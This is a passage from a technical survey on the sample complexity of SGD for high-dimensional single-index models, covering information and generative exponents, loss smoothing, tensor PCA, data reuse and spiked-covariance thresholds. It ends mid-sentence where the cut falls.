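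The recovery theorem assumes a start with positive overlap, which a random start has half the time. For even k, a negative start still works, since the weights then converge to −θ*. For odd k, the drift m^(k−1) is positive whether the overlap m is positive or negative, so a negative overlap rises towards zero and stalls there. The lower bound for k ≥ 3 requires a step size of at most about 1/√(nd). For larger steps, up to order 1/d, the same argument rules out success only below about d^(k/2) samples.

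### Search and descent

Ben Arous and colleagues call the time before weak recovery the search phase and the time after it the descent phase. Once m is of order one, the factor m^(k−1) no longer slows the drift. They report that the descent takes a number of samples proportional to d, whatever the link function. The update rule gives this figure if the step size is raised to order 1/d for the descent. With the smaller search step d^(−k/2), the descent takes about d^(k/2) samples, which is still a vanishing fraction of d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. At d = 1,000 and k = 3, this is about 32,000 samples compared with a million.

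Their simulations in 3,000 dimensions show the two phases. Runs from a random start, with 300,000 samples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, used nearly all their data while the overlap was negligible, and then the overlap rose quickly. The time of the rise varied from run to run, as expected when the accumulated noise is as large as the starting overlap. Runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 converged to θ* within 1.5 million samples for both link functions and stayed close to the curve that gradient descent on the average loss would follow. A good starting point therefore removes nearly all of the difference between easy and hard link functions.

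The outcome can also change if the model's activation function has different Hermite coefficients from the true link function. Each squared coefficient in the average product of prediction and label is then replaced by the product of the two functions' coefficients, which can be negative. Ben Arous and colleagues give a case in which this average is proportional to m² − m⁴, where m is the overlap. It peaks at m = 1/√2, so SGD reaches an overlap of about 0.71 within roughly d log d samples and then stays there for any polynomial number of steps. If the first nonzero product is negative, the equator is a local minimum of the loss, and the weights do not leave it in polynomial time.

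### Ordinary SGD, without the projection

Practitioners do not rescale the weights to length one after every step, and they use much larger steps than d^(−k/2). The upper bounds do not depend on the rescaling. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) analyses SGD without it and, for inputs with the same variance in every direction, proves weak recovery with the step sizes and sample counts in the table, up to logarithmic and slowly growing factors. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) also obtains a d^(−k/2) step size and d^(k−1) samples for spherical SGD, under a richer data model.

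The lower bound was harder to extend, because without the projection the length of the weights changes during training and a large step might in principle help. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, closed this gap. Each update adds a multiple a_t of the current input to the weights, so after T steps

w = w₀ + η·(a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T).

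If the multiples were constants of order one, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction. Their component along θ* would be about η√T and their length about η√(dT), so the overlap would stay near 1/√d however large T is. The faint drift adds about η·T·m^(k−1) along θ*. With m = 1/√d, this exceeds the random component η√T only when T is above d^(k−1). Both terms are proportional to η, so in this calculation a larger step size makes the weights longer but doesn't reduce the number of steps needed for the drift to exceed the random component.

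The real multiples depend on the current input and on all earlier ones, and the main task of the proof is to show that the walk still behaves like this. The theorem covers two-layer networks of width up to polynomial in d, with standard activation functions such as ReLU. It assumes Gaussian inputs, the correlation loss, one example per step and a bounded target function. The step size can be as large as about 1/√d, up to logarithms and a factor depending on k. At d = 1,000 and k = 3, that is a thousand times the step size in the table. Under these conditions, the loss stays close to its starting value for about d^(k−1) steps, or d steps if k = 1.

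The target must be bounded, which excludes z³ − 3z but allows z²·exp(−z²), for which the bound is about d³. Barzilai and Shamir also treat deeper networks, provided that rare examples do not dominate the gradients. They verify this condition for two-layer networks but assume it for deeper ones.

Their other main example is the target sin(⟨u, x⟩), where u is a vector of length √d. Its information exponent is one because the first Hermite coefficient of sin(√d·z), which is √d·e^(−d/2), is not zero. But this coefficient is exponentially small, and they prove that SGD on a two-layer network makes essentially no progress for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. Sample counts such as d^(k−1) therefore depend on the link function staying fixed as d grows, and also on the inputs being independent. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that when the learner chooses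 its inputs, the information exponent no longer indicates how well SGD performs.

### Averaging the loss over a wide neighbourhood

About d samples contain enough information to determine θ* for any fixed link function of this kind, so for k ≥ 3 one-pass SGD uses far more samples than necessary. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, close part of this gap by changing the function that SGD descends. They replace the loss at w with its average over the points (w + λz)/‖w + λz‖, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The smoothing radius λ can be as large as d^(1/4). When d is 10,000, this maximum is 10, which puts the averaged points at an angle of 84 degrees to w.

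The case k = 3 shows where the gain comes from. A point in the neighbourhood has overlap of about (m + λζ)/λ, where ζ = ⟨z, θ*⟩ has a random sign and a typical size of 1/√d. The average of the cubed overlap is m³/λ³ + 3m/(λd), because the odd powers of ζ cancel. Its slope in m is

3m²/λ³ + 3/(λd).

While m is below λ/√d, the second term is larger and does not depend on m, so the drift no longer vanishes at the equator. At the start the drift is smaller than before by a factor of λ, but the gradient noise shrinks by a factor of λ³, because an example's responses at widely spread points largely cancel. Repeating the step-size calculation at m = λ/√d gives a largest step of λ⁴/d^(3/2) and a sample count of d²/λ². Beyond that overlap, plain SGD needs another d²/λ² samples.

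With λ = d^(1/4), the number of samples needed is d^(3/2), or about 32,000 in 1,000 dimensions, compared with a million for plain SGD. A larger λ does not help. Averaging over directions removes most of an example's response but leaves a part that depends on the length of x, and that length varies by a relative amount of about 1/√d. Once λ passes d^(1/4), this part dominates the noise and shrinks no faster than the signal as λ grows.

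For k ≥ 3, Damian and colleagues prove that smoothed one-pass SGD reaches a loss of ε with d^(k−1)·λ^(4−2k) + d/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors, for any λ from 1 to d^(1/4). This is the old rate at λ = 1, and it falls to d^(k/2) + d/ε at λ = d^(1/4). They assume Gaussian inputs, a known link function whose slope grows at most polynomially, and a positive initial overlap with the hidden direction of at least order 1/√d.

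They also tested the predicted exponent. For k = 3, 4 and 5 and dimensions from 256 to 8,192, they counted the samples needed to bring the squared overlap to one half and fitted a power of d to the counts. The fitted exponents were close to k/2 in all three cases.

### The limit for correlational methods

Damian and colleagues complement their algorithm with a lower bound for correlational statistical query methods. Such a method has access to the data only through averages of the form E[y·h(x)], for any chosen function h, and each average comes with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on the correlation loss fits this description, since its gradient is an average of y times a function of x. With the squared loss, the part of the gradient that involves the labels has the same form.

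In high dimensions there are exponentially many candidate directions with pairwise overlaps of about 1/√d, and their target functions have pairwise correlations of only about d^(−k/2). If τ² is much larger than d^(−k/2), a single query h can have a correlation above τ with only a few of these functions. An answer of "about zero" then eliminates few candidates, so the method needs exponentially many queries. The theorem therefore requires τ to be at most about d^(−k/4), up to logarithms. An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n, so reaching this tolerance takes about d^(k/2) samples, the same order as the smoothed algorithm needs.

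That last substitution is a heuristic, because the theorem allows worst-case errors while sampling errors are random. Barzilai and Shamir show that when the label is one unknown coordinate of an input in {−1, +1}^d, SGD on a simple sparse network finds the coordinate from about log d samples. A worst-case bound of this type, for the wider class of statistical queries, predicts a number polynomial in d. The limit also no longer applies when training in effect transforms the labels, as it can when data are reused. The number of samples then depends on the generative exponent, which is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce.

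### The same problem as a noisy tensor

The number d^(k/2) was already known from tensor principal component analysis (tensor PCA), where the task is to recover a hidden unit vector θ* from a noisy tensor. A tensor of order k is an array of numbers with k indices, so a vector has order one and a matrix order two. Each entry of the noisy tensor is a product of k coordinates of θ*, such as θ*_i·θ*_j·θ*_l when k = 3, plus independent Gaussian noise of size 1/√n.

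Damian and colleagues connect this problem to tensor PCA. For the link function He_k, minimising the correlation loss on n samples is the same as maximising the inner product between a tensor built from w and a tensor averaged over the data. When k = 3, the entries of the data tensor with three different indices are, up to a constant, the averages of y·x_i·x_j·x_l. Averages of y·x and of second-order products similarly reveal θ* when k is 1 or 2. The data tensor equals the tensor built from θ* plus noise of about 1/√n per entry. This noise has a different structure from the noise in tensor PCA, so the correspondence suggests theorems but doesn't by itself prove them.

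The partial trace, a simple estimator for tensor PCA, explains where d^(k/2) comes from. For k = 3, it sets two of the tensor's indices equal and sums over them, which leaves a vector. The signal part of this vector is θ* multiplied by Σθ*_i² = 1, so it has length 1. Each coordinate of the noise part is a sum of d entries of size 1/√n, so it has size about √(d/n), and the whole noise part has length about d/√n. When n is well above d², the noise is much shorter than the signal, and the vector points approximately along θ*.

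With d^(3/2) samples, the noise has length d^(1/4) and the overlap is d^(−1/4). In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.1, ten times the overlap of a random start. From an overlap of m₀, plain SGD with the best step size needs about d/m₀^(2(k−2)) samples. For k = 3 and m₀ = d^(−1/4), this is d^(3/2), so the two stages together need about d^(3/2) samples, compared with d² for SGD from a random start. The same calculation gives d^(k/2) for every odd k. For even k, the partial trace is a matrix, and its leading eigenvector recovers θ* directly from about d^(k/2) samples. Smoothing with a very large λ turns the gradient into this partial trace, so the smoothed algorithm is a gradient-based version of the older estimator.

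Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *How to iron out rough landscapes and get optimal performances*, had already used the idea on tensors. The irregularities of the loss at distant points are nearly independent, so averaging the gradient over many random positions cancels them and keeps the common pull towards θ*. Their evidence for k ≥ 3 came from physics calculations and simulations. Computing a smoothed gradient takes extra computation at each step, and *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (2025) avoids this by using only stochastic gradients in its iterations.

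Recovery in tensor PCA becomes possible in principle at d samples, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that succeeds with fewer than d^(k/2). Researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail between these two thresholds, and most expect all efficient algorithms to fail there.

### Averaging the weights along a noisy run

Smoothing requires an explicit change to the loss, but Wei, Damian and Lee (2026) get a similar effect from noise in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent in continuous time with fresh random noise added at every instant. They run it on the sphere with so much noise that the weights move almost freely and stay near the equator throughout. The weights at any single moment are useless as an estimate of the hidden direction, but their average over a long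 run is a good estimate.

Without the loss gradient, the weights wander over the sphere, visiting all directions equally, and average to zero. The gradient deflects their path slightly at every point, and these deflections add up to the gradient averaged over the sphere. For odd k, this averaged gradient points along the partial trace. For even k, the average of the weights contains no information about the hidden direction, but the leading eigenvector of the average of wwᵀ recovers it up to sign.

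For the single-index model, the theorem shows that about d^(k/2) samples are enough for recovery when k is even, and about d^((k+1)/2) when k is odd. At k = 3 this is d², no better than plain SGD. For odd k, running one-pass SGD on further samples, starting from the averaged weights, reduces the total to about d^(k/2). The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, the correlation loss, a known link function with bounded values and derivatives, and a run whose length grows at least as fast as d^k. The first stage is not one-pass because, unlike the smoothed algorithm, it uses the whole dataset at every moment.

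The lower bounds of order d^(k−1) don't conflict with these results because they apply to the weights that one-pass SGD holds at a given step. Wei and colleagues conjecture that the gradient noise in ordinary minibatch SGD can replace the Langevin noise. Their simulations use minibatch SGD with one randomly drawn example per step, in 100 dimensions and for k = 3, 4 and 5. The individual weights stayed near the equator while the averaged quantities converged to θ*. This supports the mechanism, but the simulations used only one small dimension, so they don't test the power of d.

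*Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA* (Das and Schramm, 2026) extends the result for tensors. The algorithm has two stages, both using the same noisy tensor. The first stage starts from a random point and runs for a long time at high noise. The average of that run gives the starting point for the second stage, which climbs to θ* at low noise. For every k ≥ 3, the algorithm achieves strong recovery once n is at least a large constant times d^(k/2). The second stage is hard to analyze because its starting point depends on the same noise that distorts the loss, and most of the proof deals with that dependence. For odd k, the first stage runs for a time of about d^(2k−2), far longer than the older spectral methods need. In their companion analysis of vectors with entries ±1, Das and Schramm attribute the long running time to their proof technique.

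In their work on tensor PCA, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath conjectured that Langevin dynamics with a fixed noise level and a random start fails to find θ* in polynomial time when n is well below d^(k−1). The new algorithm does not contradict this, since it averages the path and then changes the noise level. Das and Schramm believe the averaging is necessary because at high noise the position at any one time is almost unrelated to θ*, and at low noise the process should stay trapped near the equator. Trapping has been proved only for special starting distributions that depend on the noise in the tensor, not for a random start.

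## Do reused data and larger steps reduce the samples needed?

One-pass SGD needs about d^(k−1) samples, and smoothing its loss lowers this to about d^(k/2). Both figures apply to methods that use the labels only through averages of the form E[y·h(x)]. Squaring the labels or discarding the small ones before averaging makes θ* much easier to find for many link functions. Gradient descent has a similar effect on its own if it takes two steps on the same example and the first step is large enough.

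### What changing the labels does

The label y = z³ − 3z, where z = ⟨x, θ*⟩, has information exponent 3, so the average of y·z is zero. This product equals z²(z² − 3), which is negative when |z| < √3 and positive when |z| > √3. The negative and positive contributions cancel exactly. The cancellation depends on how much weight each label gets, and most changes to the labels break it.

Cubing the labels gives E[y³·z] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324, so y³ has information exponent 1. Squaring them gives an even function of z, so its first coefficient is zero. Its second coefficient is E[y²(z² − 1)] = 42 − 6 = 36, so y² has information exponent 2.

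A cruder transformation shows how much this can save. The label exceeds 2 in absolute value exactly when |z| does, and y and z then have the same sign. Suppose we keep only these examples, about 4.6% of the data, and replace each label by its sign. The average of label times input then has a component of 0.108 along θ* and noise of length √(0.0455·d/n), so

overlap ≈ 1/√(1 + 3.9·d/n).

In 1,000 dimensions, 4,000 examples give an overlap of 0.71. One-pass SGD on the original labels needs about a million.

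The generative exponent k* is the smallest information exponent that any function of the labels can produce. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced it and gave an equivalent definition that needs no search over functions: k* is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which the average of He_j(z) over examples with the same label is nonzero for some labels. For z³ − 3z, every example with the label 18 has z = 3, so the average of z at that label is 3 and k* = 1. Bruna and Hsu motivate the generative exponent by noting that re-encoding the labels can change the information exponent, which therefore cannot measure a problem's intrinsic difficulty.

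For some link functions, no transformation of the labels lowers the exponent. With y = z²·exp(−z²), each label between 0 and 1/e comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, the Gaussian density and the slope of the link function make the probability of each value proportional to 1/|z² − 1|, so the average of z² − 1 is zero. The odd orders vanish because the link function is even. The generative exponent is 4, the same as the information exponent.

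This balance breaks if we replace z by 1.1z in the same formula. The two probabilities no longer match, and k* drops to 2. *The Generative Leap* (2025) proves more generally that almost every linear change to the projections, made before the link function is applied, gives an exponent of 2 or less. The result also covers multi-index models, where the label depends on a few planted directions instead of one. But a tiny change may matter only in very high dimension, as with the faint linear term in the previous section.

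Damian and colleagues also proved that statistical query methods and methods based on low-degree polynomials of the data need at least about d^(k*/2) samples to succeed in polynomial time. Statistical query methods may use the average of any function of x and y, up to a tolerance. The low-degree result rests on a standard conjecture. A partial-trace estimator applied to transformed labels succeeds with about d^(k*/2) samples, or d if that is larger. Exhaustive search needs only order d samples, so efficient methods in these families need more than that only when k* exceeds 2.

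No polynomial link function has this gap. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for any polynomial, some power of the label has information exponent at most 2, or exactly 1 if the polynomial is not even. The required power depends only on the polynomial's degree and, if the polynomial is not even, on the size of its odd part.

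### How two steps on one example create powers of the label

Take one neuron with a smooth activation h, and let u = ⟨w, x⟩ be its response to an example (x, y). With the correlation loss, a gradient step of size η changes the weights to w + η·y·h′(u)·x. The response to the same example then becomes

u + η‖x‖²·y·h′(u) ≈ u + s·y·h′(u), where s = ηd,

because ‖x‖² is close to d. The label is now inside the neuron's response. A second step on the same example, of size γ, adds γ·y·h′(u + s·y·h′(u))·x to the weights, and a Taylor expansion of the factor in front of x gives

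y·h′(u) + s·y²·h′(u)·h″(u) + (s²/2)·y³·h′(u)²·h‴(u) + …

The first term is the ordinary one-pass gradient. The other terms contain the square and cube of the label, which the loss does not explicitly include.

A fresh example would not produce them, because the first step changes the response to a new input x̃ by η·y·h′(u)·⟨x, x̃⟩, which is smaller by a factor of about √d and unrelated to the new label. The effect comes from the component of the weights along the training input. In the classification models, the same kind of component memorised the noise in individual examples and could greatly increase the test error. Here it carries each label into the next gradient, even though the weights have not yet become more aligned with θ*.

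Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, found this mechanism, which they call hidden progress. They take two gradient steps on the same batch of n = αd examples. If some polynomial of the label has information exponent 1, the weights have a positive overlap with the planted direction after the second step, for any fixed α > 0. Their theorem assumes a suitable step size and weight decay, and a smooth activation whose derivatives meet further conditions.

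Their simulations used a single ReLU neuron in 5,000 dimensions with n = 3d. For z³ − 3z, the overlap became clearly positive after two steps on the same batch, while the neuron learned nothing from steps on fresh batches of the same size. ReLU's second derivative is zero on both sides of its kink and undefined at the kink, so the simulations suggest that the smoothness assumption is needed more for the proof than for the mechanism.

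For the fourth Hermite polynomial, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, neither method learned anything within a number of steps independent of d. Because this polynomial is even, every function of its labels is also even, and the best achievable exponent is 2. The overlap then grows by a constant factor per step, as in one-pass SGD with k = 2, so learning takes a number of steps proportional to log d.

Lee and colleagues used this idea to prove a complete learning guarantee. Their algorithm draws a fresh batch for every two steps, so it uses each example twice. It trains a two-layer network to small test error on any polynomial link function with d samples, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with the degree. For other link functions, it needs about d^(k*−1) samples when k* is above 2. Reusing data replaces the information exponent in the one-pass formula with the generative exponent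 k*. The result disproved a 2023 conjecture by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that SGD on reused data could do no better than d^(k/2) samples.

The proof needs two step sizes. The first step must be close to 1/d, or the powers of the label have too little effect. A second step of the same size would make the renormalisation loss too large, because that loss grows with the square of the step. Lee and colleagues therefore move the weights most of the way back towards their values before the two steps. If they keep a fraction f of the movement, the signal is multiplied by f and the renormalisation loss by f². They also give the neurons polynomial activations with random coefficients, so that some neurons produce the power that the unknown link function requires.

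The experiment is closer to ordinary practice than the theorem is. A network of 1,024 ReLU neurons learned z³ − 3z from a single batch reused for 16,384 steps, with step size 1/d. It reached a low test error with n of order d. One-pass SGD with batches of eight did not reach weak recovery even with more than order d² samples. The theorem covers only pairs of steps, so this result supports the broader claim that repetition helps but does not test the proof's algorithm.

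In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) train on one example at a time. They compute the gradient at a look-ahead point w − ρ∇L(w) and apply it to the original weights w. A positive ρ gives the extragradient method, and a negative ρ gives sharpness-aware minimisation, which suppressed noise memorisation in an earlier section. In both cases the second gradient contains powers of the label, and with suitable settings d·(log d)² samples are enough for any polynomial link function. The researchers also note that real image collections contain near-duplicates, so a single pass over them already repeats some data.

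### The first step has to be large enough

The transformed terms carry factors of s, so a tiny first step makes them useless. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, worked out how the sample count depends on s. For z³ − 3z, the update of the overlap m from the previous section gains one term. Leaving out constants,

m ← m + γ·(m² + s·m) ± γ − γ²·d·m.

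The m² comes from the label itself, which has information exponent 3, and the s·m comes from its square, which has exponent 2. At the start m is 1/√d, so the new term is larger when s exceeds 1/√d. The overlap then grows by a factor of 1 + γs per step. The renormalisation loss γ²dm stays below the drift γsm if γ is below s/d, so training takes about 1/(γs) = d/s² samples, up to a logarithm. When s is below 1/√d, the old count of d² applies. Together,

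samples ≈ min(d², d/s²).

The cubed label adds a drift of order s² that does not depend on m, but this saves at most a logarithmic factor.

Tsiolis and colleagues also propose an algorithm, alternating SGD, that updates the first-layer weights only once per example. The model is a·h(⟨w, x⟩) with a = 1. For each example, a step of size η first moves the output weight to 1 + η·y·h(u). The gradient for w contains the output weight as a factor, so the step on w becomes

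γ·[y·h′(u) + η·y²·h(u)·h′(u)]·x.

The squared label appears because both layers use the same example. The algorithm then resets the output weight to 1 and draws a new example. Here s = η, because the label reaches the gradient through the output weight rather than through ‖x‖². The sample count is the smaller of d² and d/η², which are equal at η = d^(−1/2).

For batch reuse s is ηd, and substituting it gives the smaller of d² and 1/(η²d), with the crossover at η = d^(−3/2). The general formula of Tsiolis and colleagues leads to the same result. Write k_j for the information exponent of the j-th power of the label. The count is then the minimum over j of

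(ηd)^(−2(j−1)) · d^(max(k_j − 1, 1)).

For z³ − 3z, with k₁ = 3, k₂ = 2 and k₃ = 1, the three terms are d², 1/(η²d) and d/(ηd)⁴. The third is never the smallest, because ηd is at most of order one, and the first two are equal at η = d^(−3/2). The paper's main text gives a stricter condition for the one-pass count, η below d^(−(k+1)/2), which is d^(−2) here. That condition is sufficient but not sharp, because the second term is still d³ at that step size, well above d². The appendix uses d^(−3/2).

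The table gives the counts in 1,000 dimensions.

| s | η in alternating SGD | η in batch reuse | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.032 (crossover) | 0.032 | 0.000032 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The counts leave out constants and logarithms. Including the factor log d would raise the last one to about 7,000.

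One-pass SGD on this link function can use steps of at most about d^(−3/2), the same size as the crossover for batch reuse. Repeating every step at a size taken from the one-pass theory would therefore gain at most a constant factor. The first step can be larger because the algorithm uses it only to compute the second gradient, so its effect on the weights need not last.

Tsiolis and colleagues simulated alternating SGD on z³ − 3z in 50 dimensions, using one neuron with the same function as its activation. They tried 50 values of η between 0.001 and 1 and recorded the sample sizes at which the overlap reached 0.5. As predicted, the required sample size was flat for small η and fell like 1/η² beyond a critical value. In further runs with d = 25 and 75, the critical value decreased with d, and it was much smaller for batch reuse than for alternating SGD.

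These runs are stronger evidence for the two phases than for the power of d. The predicted crossover for alternating SGD falls only from 0.2 to 0.12 as the dimension rises from 25 to 75. The runs also used batches of 128 examples, whereas the theorem assumes one example per step.

Training on the full data set reuses every example at every step, yet the best upper bounds for its small-step limit, gradient flow, still contained the information exponent. The dependence on step size may explain this older result. In the two-step calculation, the y² term vanishes as the first step shrinks to zero. But a full-batch run uses each example many times, and small changes to the response can add up, so this calculation does not settle that case.

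Deeper networks can produce higher powers of the label. Tsiolis and colleagues extend alternating SGD to a sparse network with D layers, where the update contains powers up to D. The extension assumes that certain Hermite coefficients are positive, which they find hard to verify in general but check for a three-layer network with squared activations.

### Repetition and averaging save different amounts

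Smoothing and data reuse improve different parts of the exponent. Smoothing replaces k − 1 with k/2, and reuse with a large first step replaces k with k*. Tsiolis and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen, Wu and others that reaches the optimal rate by combining the two, adding weight perturbation and averaging to a generalised gradient. The table compares the methods at d = 1,000, again without constants and logarithms.

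| Method | Samples | z³ − 3z (k = 3, k* = 1) | z²·exp(−z²) (k = 4, k* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | d^(k−1) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Smoothed one-pass SGD | d^(k/2) | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two steps per example | d^(k*−1), at least d | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Two steps per example with averaging | d^(k*/2), at least d | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

### One large step, and what lazy training leaves out

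A large step also matters when a network sees each example only once, but for a different reason. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) studied a two-layer network with N neurons, where N, n and d grow in proportion. They took one gradient step on the first layer, then fitted the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data.

The first step moves every neuron in almost the same direction:

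w_i ← w_i + η·μ₁·a_i·v, where v = (1/n) Σ y_j x_j.

Here μ₁ is the average slope of the activation, and a_i is the neuron's output weight, of size about 1/√N. The vector v is the plain average from the start of the report. It equals cθ* plus noise, where c is the average slope of the link function, and its length is √(c² + E[y²]·d/n).

With η of order one, each neuron has length one but moves by only about 1/√N. Because the neurons all move along the same line, the change can still be visible in the weight matrix as a whole. One singular value separates from the rest when η·μ₁·‖v‖ exceeds (N/d)^(1/4). This is a BBP transition, the point at which a planted direction first stands out from a noise spectrum. For tanh neurons and the link function max(0, z) minus its mean, with N = d and n = 4d, the transition occurs at η of about 2.9.

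This spike does not yet help with the nonlinear part of the link function. Ba and colleagues proved, for odd activations such as tanh, that after a gradient step of order one the trained features behave in ridge regression like linear functions of the input plus independent noise. The step improves on the random initial features if both average slopes are nonzero, but the error cannot fall below that of the best linear model. For the shifted ReLU link function, the best linear model leaves 27% of the variance unexplained.

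With a step size η of order √N, each neuron's weight vector moves by a distance comparable to its length. The neuron's response becomes h(⟨w_i, x⟩ + b_i⟨v, x⟩), where b_i differs between neurons. The output layer can combine these responses into a nonlinear function of ⟨v, x⟩, and Ba and colleagues proved that the error falls below the linear limit for certain link functions. Much larger steps would make the update far larger than the initial weights, and the responses would grow without bound.

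The same distinction separates lazy training from feature learning. Whether a network is lazy depends on how its output scales with its width. If the output weights are large enough, tiny movements of many neurons add up to a large change in the output. The network can then fit its training data while every neuron stays near its random start, and it behaves like a kernel method, a linear model on fixed features. If the output weights are smaller by a factor of √N, the neurons have to move much further to fit the data. Ba and colleagues trained ReLU networks in 512 dimensions on a target made of two ReLU neurons, using both scalings, until the training loss was below 0.001. The neurons turned towards the target directions only with the smaller output weights.

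Lee and colleagues note that kernel methods such as lazy training need about d^q samples to learn a polynomial of degree q in d dimensions, which is about a billion for a cubic in 1,000 dimensions.

However, a single large step cannot replace data reuse. For z³ − 3z, the average slope c is zero, so v is entirely noise and a larger η only produces a stronger spike in a random direction. Ba and colleagues assume that c is nonzero, which means the information exponent is one.

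### Standard networks near the limit of order d

Most of the algorithms above contain unusual components, such as look-ahead points or output weights that reset after every example, which recent work has tried to remove. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, train a two-layer network by gradient descent, first the inner layer and then the output layer. For polynomial link functions that meet their conditions, the test error tends to zero with about d samples and about d² computing time. The number of samples cannot be reduced by a power of d, and neither can the computing time, because reading d examples of d numbers takes d² operations.

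The derivation again starts from small weights. Let the activation have slope 0 and curvature 1 at zero, so that h′(u) ≈ u for small u, and let ℓ′(0, y) be the slope of the loss at an output of zero. A gradient step on a neuron with output weight a is then

w ← w − η·a·M·w, where M = (1/n) Σ ℓ′(0, y_i)·x_i x_iᵀ.

Repeating this multiplies w by the same matrix each time. This is power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's leading eigenvectors, which here span the planted directions. With n close to d, the noise in M is not negligible. A fixed number of steps would leave some of it in the weights, so the number of steps has to grow with d. With several planted directions, training for too long makes all neurons turn towards the strongest direction and lose the others. The step size must also be moderately large, because power iteration no longer describes the training at small learning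 rates.

The label enters M only through ℓ′(0, y), so the loss function determines how the labels are transformed. The squared loss gives −y, the absolute loss gives −sign(y), and the Huber loss gives a clipped version of −y. The theorem requires the transformed labels to carry second-order information about every planted direction, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that for any fixed loss one can construct a target that fails this requirement. The function z³ − 3z fails it for all three losses, because each transforms the label into an odd function of z, whose average product with z² − 1 is zero. Covering this target would take a loss for which ℓ′(0, y) is not an odd function of y.

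The theorem also excludes targets in which the network can find some planted directions only after it has learned others. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether their method extends to these targets. Their sample count omits factors that grow more slowly than any power of d, so it would be the same whether the network needed d/2 examples or 6d.

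## What happens when samples and dimension grow in proportion?

In the proportional regime, n and d grow with n/d fixed at δ, so theorists can distinguish d/2 examples from 6d. The threshold for weak recovery is then a value of δ that they can compute and compare with simulations. It depends on details that the power laws ignore, such as the loss function, the activation and the starting point. In most of the results below, it is the value at which an eigenvector of a random matrix begins to align with the planted direction.

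### A spike in a covariance matrix

In the simplest case, the data are n unlabeled Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, with variance 1 + λ along a planted unit vector v and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to v. Their covariance matrix is I + λvvᵀ, and statisticians call λ the size of the spike. Principal component analysis (PCA) estimates v by the direction in which the sample varies most, which is the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ.

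Without a spike, every direction has variance 1, but the sample eigenvalues spread over an interval, called the bulk, whose upper end is (1 + √(d/n))². With 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, the bulk runs from 0.09 to 2.91. PCA can therefore find a direction whose sample variance is nearly three times its true variance, even though the data have no preferred direction.

A large enough spike adds one eigenvalue above the bulk. The *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) derive its position, which is (1 + λ)(1 + d/(nλ)) for noise of variance 1. This expression is smallest at λ = √(d/n), where it equals the upper end of the bulk. For smaller spikes no eigenvalue separates, and the overlap of the leading eigenvector with v tends to zero. This is the BBP transition, which Baik, Ben Arous and Péché described in 2005. Recovery requires λ² > d/n, and the overlap then satisfies

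overlap² → (1 − d/(nλ²)) / (1 + d/(nλ)).

Paul, Nadler, and Johnstone and Lu established versions of this formula between 2007 and 2009, and it appears in this form in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026).

In the example, d/n is 0.5 and the threshold is λ = 0.71. A spike of 1.5 produces an eigenvalue of 3.33 and an overlap of 0.76. A spike of 0.5 leaves the largest eigenvalue at 2.91, as in pure noise, even though the variance along v is 50% higher than in any other direction. Finding this spike takes more than 2,000 samples. If v has no special structure such as sparsity, the BBP threshold is the limit for any method, according to a 2018 proof by Perry and colleagues cited in *The Phase Transition in Online PCA* (Dey, 2026).

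### The same threshold for a signal without labels

When the labels are hidden, the two clouds of the first section, x = yμ + ξ, have the spiked covariance matrix σ²I + μμᵀ. Dividing by σ² gives a spike of size λ = ‖μ‖²/σ², so the condition λ² > d/n becomes n‖μ‖⁴ > σ⁴d. This is also the condition for ReLU classifiers trained with labels.

When d is much larger than n, the inner products between examples explain this condition. For two different examples, ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ is y_i y_j‖μ‖² plus noise of size σ²√d. These inner products form an n × n matrix. The signal part has a single nonzero eigenvalue, n‖μ‖², and its eigenvector is the list of hidden labels. The noise part is a symmetric random matrix whose largest eigenvalue is about 2σ²√(nd). The diagonal entries are all close to σ²d + ‖μ‖², so they shift every eigenvalue by about the same amount and can be ignored.

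The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the rule for a matrix of this kind. Let ξ₀ be the planted eigenvalue divided by half the largest noise eigenvalue. The leading eigenvector carries information about the planted one only if ξ₀ exceeds 1, in which case their squared overlap is 1 − 1/ξ₀². In this setting, ξ₀² is n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d).

The overlap with μ itself contains the same factor:

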